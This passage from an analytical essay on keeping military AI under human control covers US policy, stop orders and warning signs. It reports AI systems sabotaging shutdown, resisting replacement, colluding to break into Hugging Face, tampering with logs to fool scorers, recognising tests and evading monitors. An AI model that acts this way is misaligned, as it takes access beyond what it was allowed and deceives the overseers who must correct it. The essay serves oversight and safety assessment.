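One system may also have different authority for different decisions. It might shoot down missiles on its own, wait for approval before bombing a headquarters, and only recommend changes to the campaign. The assessor should go through the table for each kind of decision, including those that matter after a ceasefire. If the system judges whether the enemy has broken the truce, for example, it could restart the war without disobeying anyone.

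### When officers approve whatever the system recommends

A system that only makes recommendations can still have a lot of power. The most prominent recent case is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In press reports, US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

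Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. His answer suggests that an assessor would need the military's own logs to find out.

None of these reports suggests that Maven pursued an aim of its own, so the strike isn't an example of the "Terminator" scenario. But if the officials are right about over-reliance, the people who approved the strike missed a mistake, and human approvers might equally miss a system that was trying to prolong the war. Such a system could list the aggressive options first, or predict that a ceasefire would collapse, and officers would then order the attacks without the system having to fire anything itself.

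To test whether officers check targets before approving them, an assessor could plant errors. In a realistic exercise with 1,000 targets, the assessor could include 50 that break the rules of engagement and count how many of those the officers reject. If they reject only 20, their approval isn't much of a safeguard. This is a better test than the approval rate, which may be high because the system's recommendations are good.

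### How fast people have to respond

Officers working in parallel could check a thousand targets in 24 hours, even though that is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, which about 63 officers could cover by each working an eight-hour shift. A large military could find that many officers, so the number of targets alone doesn't force a state to let software approve them, although the state may be tempted to do so to save on staff.

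Extra officers don't help in air defence, because a missile may arrive very soon after radar detects it. In 2003, US Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. An operator with ten seconds to overrule a machine and no other source of information will probably accept its output.

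An assessor should use an exercise to measure how long officers need for each kind of decision, then compare that with the time the system gives them. Commanders usually have hours or days to decide whether to open a new front or accept a truce. If a system gives them only minutes, somebody should have to explain why.

### Data, networks and weapons

Current US policy favours giving AI systems more access. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January with seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels. Under the strategy,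 anyone who refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

Military data sits in many separate systems, and an AI tool that can't see where friendly troops are is also dangerous, so there is an ordinary reason to share data widely. But wide sharing makes it much harder to list everything a system can reach. An assessor should log in with the system's own credentials and see what opens, rather than rely on a diagram of approved connections. The assessor should also check for indirect access, since the system may be able to instruct other software agents or send messages that soldiers would take for orders.

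If the same model drafts the campaign plan and helps an officer review it, a flaw in the model's aims could affect both the plan and the review. A different developer's model would be a better reviewer, though the two models might still share some flaws.

A third project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The name presumably comes from the novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wins a real war that he believes is a training exercise. A model could train on thousands of practice campaigns in simulations like these, and might learn from them to treat victory as its aim.

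### Stopping the system in the middle of a task

Assessors should find out who has the authority to stop the system and whether a stop order would work. The order may have to travel over a network that the system manages. It may reach the main system but not the agents it has already sent out. If the officers who used to plan operations have moved to other jobs, there may be nobody ready to take over, so a commander may hesitate to give the order. The best evidence is a drill in which somebody stops the system without warning during a busy exercise and staff carry on without it.

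Lost communications are a harder problem, because a jammed drone can't receive news of a ceasefire. One remedy is to make the authority to attack expire. If weapons need a new code from a human every six hours, attacks can continue for at most six hours after a stop order is lost. The weapons themselves have to enforce this limit, since a model that would ignore a ceasefire might also ignore an expiry date. But an enemy who blocks the codes can disarm the force, so commanders under heavy jamming will want longer intervals.

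People disagree more about whether the company that built the model should be able to stop it. The January strategy called for models free of company usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and for the phrase "any lawful use" in every AI contract within 180 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in February and March, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). In September the dispute was in federal court, and many agencies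 were still using Claude.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, applies the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. These agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

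The government has a reasonable case for barring the company from switching off the model during a war. Voters can't remove a company's board as they can a president, and an enemy who broke into the company could use its off switch to disarm the country. But the rule also removes a safeguard. If Anthropic or OpenAI discovered a month into a war that its model had been faking obedience in tests, the company would have to persuade a government that was relying on the model to switch it off. A government could keep an independent check by giving a second off switch to officials outside the command that uses the system.

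The dispute was about which uses a contract should allow. A contract can't make a model obey a ceasefire, but it can keep the model away from weapons. If the contract allows "any lawful use", that protection depends on the law and the military's own rules.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive last updated in January 2023. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says the version before that update didn't require a "human in the loop", a phrase that had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve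 an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service.

The directive has two weaknesses as a protection against a war-fighting superintelligence. First, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A model that plans an entire war but leaves each launch to a person apparently falls outside this definition. Second, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

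Second, AI models change often. The directive requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The January strategy calls for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release. If a new model isn't counted as a substantial change, it could be deployed without a new review. It probably should count, because two versions of a model can behave very differently.

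The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. The directive is department policy, not law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. The strategy doesn't mention the directive by name.

The strategy has drawn particular criticism for asking the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* cites this as a sign that officials now treat safeguards as liabilities, and argues that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology, not by how reliable that technology is. The criticism seems largely fair, since the strategy requires the department to measure deployment speed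 and usage. However, it also requires measuring "mission impact", and it never defines alignment, which might refer to the aims of AI models, agreement among Pentagon offices, or both.

Readers disagree about whether NSPM-11 changed direction five months later. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift towards putting speed first, while Klare sees it as a more cautious turn. Each description fits part of the memorandum, which orders agencies to obtain the most advanced models rapidly but also requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". That is close to what an assessor would want, but it sets no time limit, and corrective action that takes two days isn't much use against a system that has resumed an offensive.

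NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, and the department doesn't seem to have published a new version.

Congress may write stricter rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require ways for operators to intervene in or stop a system's actions, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the system chose its targets. It would also write the directive's review process into law, which should put that process beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But it doesn't include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, so a system could still influence which cities or bases a president considered striking.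 Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

The same draft proposes a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon is already setting one up. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't come.

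The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, but it doesn't specify how much those systems may decide for themselves. A single headquarters could make them easier to stop, because everyone would know whom to call. It could also lead the services to adopt common control software, through which one faulty system could reach many more weapons.

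### Agreements between states

International commitments are still too vague for an assessor to rely on. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese account did include a broader line about keeping AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

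Even a written version might not mean much, since "involve" could describe an officer who approves each strike or a president who orders a war and then leaves the rest to software. It could still be useful politically, because if both leaders have said that people must stay involved, either military will find it harder to argue that the other has already removed them.

At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The rules may also fail to cover the planning system in the "Terminator" scenario if they apply only to weapons that choose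 their own targets.

### Three ways war could make things worse

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives probably the clearest account of how war itself could increase the risk of losing control. It covers every kind of war except those between great powers, so it includes civil wars, proxy wars and wars like the one between the United States and Iran. It describes three ways war could increase that risk.

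The first is pressure to deploy. A force that is short of time and resources may field an AI system before anyone has made it safe, especially if safety measures would make it slower or less capable. The pressure is stronger the more these measures reduce performance, and the more commanders value that performance over predictable weapons.

The second is wider access. In a long war, a fragile state may lose officials and officers it needs and use AI to replace them in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system would then have more information, power and autonomy to pursue a hidden aim. The effect could be much smaller, or reversed, if AI assists the remaining staff and people keep effective oversight.

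Third, problems become harder to detect and contain. Leaders who expect early deployment to bring a decisive advantage may take steps that are difficult to undo. Failures are also harder to predict because many different AI systems and people interact in a war. Kempkey and colleagues divide the difficulty into observability, attribution and intervention. For example, if shelling resumes on the second night of a truce, the government has to notice it, work out whether a person, a fault or the enemy caused it, and stop it without exposing its own troops. However, AI monitoring and open-source intelligence might make such problems easier to see.

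Kempkey and colleagues warn that loss of control is the most speculative part of their paper. They build simple mathematical models of how smaller wars could lead to great-power war or catastrophic terrorism, but they don't model loss of control because the numbers would suggest false precision. All three pathways assume that the states or groups fighting these wars obtain highly capable AI, and the researchers don't forecast when.

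The US documents give some support to the first two pathways, although they come from a great power. The Pentagon adopted its speed-first strategy seven weeks before the Iran war began, so competition can create pressure to deploy even without a major war. The strategy also gives AI access to more data, but to gain a military advantage, not because the United States has run out of officers. There is less evidence for the third pathway. The long wait for findings about Minab suggests that finding the cause of one strike can take a long time, but the Pentagon may have reasons for the delay unrelated to AI.

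Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate the risk from great-power wars. The same pressures would presumably apply there, and great powers are more likely to have the strongest models.

### Cyber agents may come before robots

A military AI agent that attacks computer networks could probably get out of control sooner than the robots people picture in this scenario. A robot army needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, and for now people supply most of these. A cyber agent works on networks from the start, and it may be able to give itself new access, since breaking into systems is its job. Klare notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is highly proficient at finding flaws in existing code. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in did not have a military job.

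It would also be easier for a cyber agent to keep fighting unnoticed after a ceasefire. Everyone nearby knows when artillery fires, but an agent that stays inside an enemy's power grid may leave no visible sign for months. Its own commanders may even want it to stay there in case the truce fails. Unless the ceasefire order specifies which access the agent must give up, it could be difficult to tell whether the agent is obeying.

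The main US directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover cyber agents. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said that the directive had probably excluded cyber systems since 2012 and that the 2023 update kept the exclusion. He added that several other policies govern cyber systems. But an assessor can't assume that a cyber agent has been through the two senior reviews the directive requires for an autonomous weapon.

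Cyber agents are less worrying in some ways. Most cyberattacks kill nobody, and defenders can often repair the damage. A large model also needs powerful computers, so it can't copy itself to just any laptop as a virus can. The most likely early case is therefore limited, such as an agent that keeps disrupting enemy railways after a truce. It would become far more dangerous if the enemy thought the disruption was preparation for a new attack, or if the agent reached hospitals, water systems or nuclear command networks.

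### Does the side that waits for humans lose?

The main argument for giving AI systems more authority is that war is becoming too fast for people. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain described a coming "hyperwar" in which people would take almost no part in observing, deciding and acting. According to this argument, a side that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. The slogan "speed wins" in the Pentagon's January strategy mostly refers to adopting new technology quickly. A military could install a new model every month and still require an officer to approve each strike.

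Adding delay to the off-switch game shows when this is true. The attack is still worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. Suppose the commander always judges correctly, but waiting for the commander loses a share *d* of the good attacks because the target gets away.

- If the system is 60% sure that the attack is good, acting at once is worth −2 and waiting is worth 6 × (1 − *d*). Waiting is better even if 90% of the targets escape.
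- If it is 95% sure, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 × (1 − *d*). Waiting is better only if fewer than about 10.5% of the targets escape.

The case for speed is strong when a system is reliably right and targets disappear quickly. Shooting down incoming missiles can meet both conditions, but bombing a bridge doesn't, because the bridge will still be there in an hour. Decisions to open a new front or reject a truce don't meet them either, because the system is less likely to know everything that matters. Those are also the decisions in which a system's desire to win would do the most harm. A state could therefore let software defend its ships and still have people decide how to fight the war and when to end it.

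Supporters of speed could reply that planning is becoming a race too. If the enemy revises its whole campaign every hour and a human staff takes a day, the staff's plan will be out of date before anyone carries it out. That may be true between two very advanced militaries, but the Iran war doesn't show it, because the United States was fighting a much weaker opponent and, by Amodei's account, people still made the final decisions. Human staff could also set limits in advance on weapons, territory and duration, and let the system replan within them. This would keep most of the speed, but something other than the system would have to enforce the limits.

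### Would armed forces give up command?

Others think militaries are among the institutions least likely to let an AI system run a war. Armed forces value obedience, test their weapons heavily and punish people who exceed their orders, and generals don't want to hand command to software. Some evidence supports this view. CSIS called the directive's senior review "incredibly rigorous", NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, and senators from both parties accepted language on human responsibility in the draft defence bill.

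However, the testing part of the argument is weaker than it was. The Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that autonomous systems work as expected against realistic enemies. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed in its budget request to cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A 30-day target for new models also leaves little time for thorough tests, and a full set of stop-order tests could take thousands of simulated campaigns for each version.

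The argument from obedience depends on whether the military's usual methods of securing obedience work on a model. Officers obey partly because of years of training among colleagues, and partly because they could lose their careers or go to prison. A model has no career to lose, and it can pass an obedience test without being obedient. Militaries also have much less experience with equipment that performs superbly but has the wrong goal than with soldiers who break under pressure or equipment that fails.

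Commanders' desire to keep command is probably the strongest argument against a loss of control, and it makes a deliberate handover unlikely. But a military could lose control without ever deciding to. In the first month, a commander might let the system recommend targets. By the third, the commander might approve them in groups, and by the sixth, object only to exceptions, each time because the system had done well so far. The commander would still have every formal power, but might no longer have a staff that could fight without the system. An assessor can check for this by asking the staff to run the war for a day with the system switched off.

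## Watching for warning signs

A system's permissions, its human staff and even its model can change during a war, so inspecting the system once before deployment isn't enough. Somebody has to keep watching for signs that it has begun to treat winning as its own purpose. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, offer a good framework for this in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They borrow "indications and warning", a method American intelligence analysts developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as troop deployments and build-ups of equipment.

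In this method, an indicator is something analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for AI: scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing obedient), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, goal misgeneralisation, and drift (good behaviour gradually declining during use). They cite indications of all seven, mostly from experiments.

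Choosing the indicators early is especially important in a war, because every warning sign will have a plausible innocent explanation. In the middle of an offensive, people can more easily dismiss a strange log entry if nobody wrote down beforehand what it would mean.

The seven indicators apply to AI systems in general and leave out the behaviour of the people in charge. The table below adapts them to the "Terminator" scenario, adds warning signs within the institution, and lists them in the order they would probably appear.

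| Sign | Where to look | Has anything like it happened? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training:** wins by breaking the rules of an exercise | Training logs | Yes, often, in coding and hacking tasks | The rules were unclear, or nobody could win by following them |
| **Testing:** ignores stop orders or reinterprets them | Stop-order tests | Yes, in shutdown experiments, but no published wargame has tested it | The order was ambiguous |
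| **Testing:** treats its overseers as adversaries | The model's written reasoning, altered logs | Yes, mostly against automated graders | The exercise told it to expect deception |
| **Deployment:** widens its own tasks | Actions that match no order | Yes, in cyber tests | The commander's orders were broad |
| **Deployment:** keeps access it no longer needs | Accounts, keys and permissions | Yes, in the July 2026 break-in | Nobody remembered to remove it |
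| **Deployment:** slants reports towards continued fighting | Forecasts compared with outcomes | No public case | The enemy really is about to attack |
| **Institution:** reviews get shorter | Time stamps on approvals | Military policy now rewards speed | Staff have become more skilled |
| **Institution:** officials waive tests | Waiver records | The Pentagon has a board that can waive requirements | An earlier test covered the same ground |
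| **Institution:** humans never overrule the system | Approval logs | Patriot crews learned to trust their software | The system is nearly always right |

The order is only approximate. An institution can start cutting corners before the system has done anything wrong.

### Breaking the rules of an exercise

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes how this first sign develops. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time. It received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the break-in and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had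 increased as training went on.

The innocent explanation was partly true here, since nobody could have done the task as intended. Impossible tasks seem to be a major cause of this behaviour. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark OpenAI was using at the time of the break-in, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed while looking for ways to cheat.

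Military exercises probably contain impossible tasks too, such as an order to take a bridge by noon when every permitted route is blocked. Developers should include some of these on purpose and reward the model for reporting that it can't succeed within the rules. They should also track how often the model breaks rules during training. OpenAI measured the increase in rule-breaking only after the break-in, although the evidence had been in its logs for months.

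### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is probably the best-documented case of several signs appearing together. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

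- **Around 26 May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the store to exchange messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents gained administrator access to the store and created accounts that would let them return.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
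- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity crashed the store. Staff found that agents had taken it over, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and discover that its agents were probably responsible.

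OpenAI had three warnings in the 46 days before the break-in. Staff investigated the June alert but let the run continue. In July they rebuilt the store, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face described an attack by an autonomous AI system but couldn't identify the model behind it. In a war, a country attacked by a runaway system might similarly be unable to tell whether the enemy government had ordered the attack.

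*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. It is based on six days at OpenAI and a study of about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

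OpenAI (2026) at first said that the models broke in to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds of agents had attacked a company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had discovered how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

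This also bears on the second sign to look for in testing, which is whether the system treats overseers as adversaries. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% made a record show a different command from the one they had run. The cases Wijk and colleagues noticed were small trials. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. That is somewhat reassuring, but a war-fighting system's overseers will probably include automated monitors.

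There is no sign that the agents refused an order to stop. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Two details should still worry anyone planning to switch off a war-fighting system.

One warning sign is how some agents reacted when Hugging Face locked them out. One agent got an error message, guessed the service was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. A war-fighting system might likewise mistake a disconnection for battle damage and try to repair the link. An explicit stop order is therefore safer than just cutting the connection.

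Access also outlasted the agents that had obtained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. A government that replaces a faulty system could have the same problem if the new system finds the old one's passwords.

### Ignoring an order to stop

The best-known evidence of models resisting shutdown comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which models worked on a task in an isolated environment that was due to shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Some models sabotaged it even when researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. A clearer instruction that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it for every model.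 Some models also claimed to have complied while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this as self-preservation. But the model may just have been trying to finish its task, and the effect of the clearer instruction suggests that some of the sabotage came from confusion about which instruction took priority. For a commander, a system that keeps fighting to finish its mission is about as bad as one that keeps fighting to survive. The difference matters mainly to the developer, who would need to correct a different flaw in each case.

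Models have also resisted replacement. In earlier experiments, several models sometimes copied themselves to another server or deleted their successor when they believed developers would replace them. Claude 3 Opus rewrote its new instructions to restore its old goal. A system that did the same after a change of government would keep fighting for the old government's aims. However, the researchers designed those situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the results don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

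The closest case from real use is civilian. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, even though the customer had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said nobody could restore the database.

A code freeze is much like a ceasefire, because the work is unfinished, the tools still work and only the permission to use them has changed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception and rudimentary self-preservation in the agent's behaviour. That may be right, but the agent could also have been honestly mistaken about restoring the database. Investigators of a broken ceasefire would face the same question while also dealing with an angry enemy.

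### Changes in how the system behaves in service

A deployed system would probably widen its tasks gradually. If a commander orders it to protect a supply road, it might attack the artillery within range of the road, then the depot that supplies the artillery, and eventually the factory that supplies the depot. Each step has a military reason, so an officer who looks at one strike at a time may never object. The assessor should compare each action with the original order and ask who approved going beyond it.

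Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Because the models were already in a hacking exercise, the institute was observing how far they would stretch a hostile task. Assessors of a war-fighting system would want to know the same thing.

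Unneeded access is easier to check for. Every account, key and permission should have an owner and an expiry date, and the assessor should look for any that the system created itself. In its July cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

Slanted reports would be the hardest of these signs to spot, because an intelligence estimate can be wrong for many honest reasons. One check is to compare the system's forecasts about truces with its forecasts about its own attacks. Suppose it gives each of 20 local truces a 30% chance of lasting a month, and 12 of them last. It also gives each of 20 planned attacks an 80% chance of success, and 10 succeed. If the forecasts were sound and the cases independent, each result would have less than a 1% chance of occurring.

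The direction of the errors is more informative than their size. A system that is merely cautious would underestimate both how often truces last and how often attacks succeed, but this one underestimates truces and overestimates attacks. Staff should make their own forecasts for the same cases, to check whether bad intelligence misled everybody. The comparison also leaves out truces that commanders rejected on the system's advice, because nobody can observe whether they would have lasted.

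### Changes in how people behave

People who work with a system every day may not notice that they have stopped supervising it. An assessor can plot the monthly median time officers spend on each kind of decision, the number of tests officials waive, and the share of recommendations officers reject. If officers rejected 30 of every 1,000 recommendations in January and none in April, either the system has improved or the officers have stopped checking. The assessor can find out which by planting some errors and seeing whether the officers catch them.

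A supplier that objects may also be easy to replace. Within hours of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, so the deal isn't proof of lower standards. But a company that learns of a warning sign in its own model will know that it could lose the contract by raising it.

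The decision on 27 June not to stop the ExploitGym run was probably the clearest institutional warning sign in the Hugging Face case. It was also understandable, because the staff were watching a hacking test, where agents routinely do suspicious things. Officers supervising a system meant to deceive, infiltrate and destroy would also find it hard to tell warning signs from expected behavior.

### What a clean record is worth

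A system that passes all 300 of its independent stop-order tests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. (A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing them all.) At that rate, it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 such decisions during a war.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A system that failed at that rate would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once over 10,000 decisions. For weapons that could start a nuclear war, testing alone can't provide enough assurance, so something outside the system has to limit what it can do.

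The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 tests were 30 slightly reworded versions of each of ten scenarios, and the rewording made no difference, they would provide about as much evidence as ten tests. Ten tests with no failures are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

The figure is much less reliable still when models recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research evaluated leading models, including o3 and o4-mini, for covert misbehaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the models often recognised in their reasoning that they were being tested, and that this made covert behaviour less common. The next table shows how much this could weaken the evidence from 300 clean tests, if a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise acts as it would in a war.

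| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that provide evidence | Failure rate the record still allows | Failures in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 80% | 60 | 5% | 490 |
| 95% | 15 | 18% | 1,800 |
| All | 0 | Any | Up to 10,000 |

The assumption is harsh, since a model that recognises a test might have obeyed the stop order anyway. But the assessor can't tell from the result whether it would have. It is also hard to know which row applies. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but it may recognise other tests without mentioning them.

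The o3 and o4-mini results are now old, but more recent evidence suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. The ExploitGym agents spent days reasoning about how a scorer would judge them. In other hacking tests, Google's Gemini broke into real companies. According to Simon Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI and software, Google said that Gemini ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target was real. The model behaved better when it thought the situation was real, but its behaviour still depended on that judgement, and a model could misjudge a real war as easily as a test.

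Reading a model's reasoning currently helps a great deal to spot warning signs. The ExploitGym agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer, and OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But models don't always disclose their real reasoning, and this may get worse. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was better at avoiding monitoring. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that week that checking models' alignment "is starting to get really hard". He thinks researchers will need new techniques, such as examining a model's internal workings.

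### What an alarm is worth

An alarm can be quite accurate and still be wrong most of the times it goes off, if what it detects is rare. Suppose one system in 1,000 has adopted winning as its own aim, and an alarm flags 90% of those systems and 1% of the others. Among 100,000 systems, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that have the aim and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be right.

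Staff who investigate such alarms will find nothing wrong more than nine times out of ten, and may start to assume that the next one is false too. The problem is worse if the alarm checks individual decisions, because at the same error rate, 10,000 decisions a day would produce about 100 false alarms a day.

Even if an alarm has only an 8% chance of being true, pausing the system is better on average when ignoring a true alarm would do more than about 12 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. Pausing a laboratory test only loses some computing time, so OpenAI's staff should clearly have paused on 27 June. OpenAI's new rules expect teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Pausing a ship's missile defences during an attack could leave it exposed, so a military should decide in advance which functions to suspend after an alarm,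 starting with new offensives and leaving close defence until last.

A second, independent check helps a lot. If staff applied one with the same accuracy to the 1,089 flagged systems, it would flag 81 of the 90 affected ones and about 10 of the harmless ones. Someone who acted only on systems that both checks flagged would be right about 89% of the time. But two checks built on the same model might make the same mistakes, and then the second would add very little.

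Test recognition undermines alarms too. Suppose an alarm would have caught 90 affected systems, but nine in ten of those recognise the test and behave well. The alarm then catches only 9, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Of the 98,992 systems that raise no alarm, 91 are affected, so a clean result lowers the chance that a system is affected from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,090.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also provide a scale for judging how serious the signs are, but they take no position on the current level. At level 0, nobody has seen any signs. At level 1, they appear only in research. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use or several studies that point to the same indicator, and level 3 requires consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level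 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work.

The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale. It showed at least three indicators, along with concealment and real damage, which fits much of level 4, but it happened in a laboratory test, which would normally suggest level 1. The scale also suits the whole industry better than a single weapon. A government that waited for "widespread" incidents before acting could lose control of a war-fighting system while the rest of the world was still at level 2. The think tank warns that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale. One confirmed refusal of a clear stop order should be enough to withdraw an armed system.

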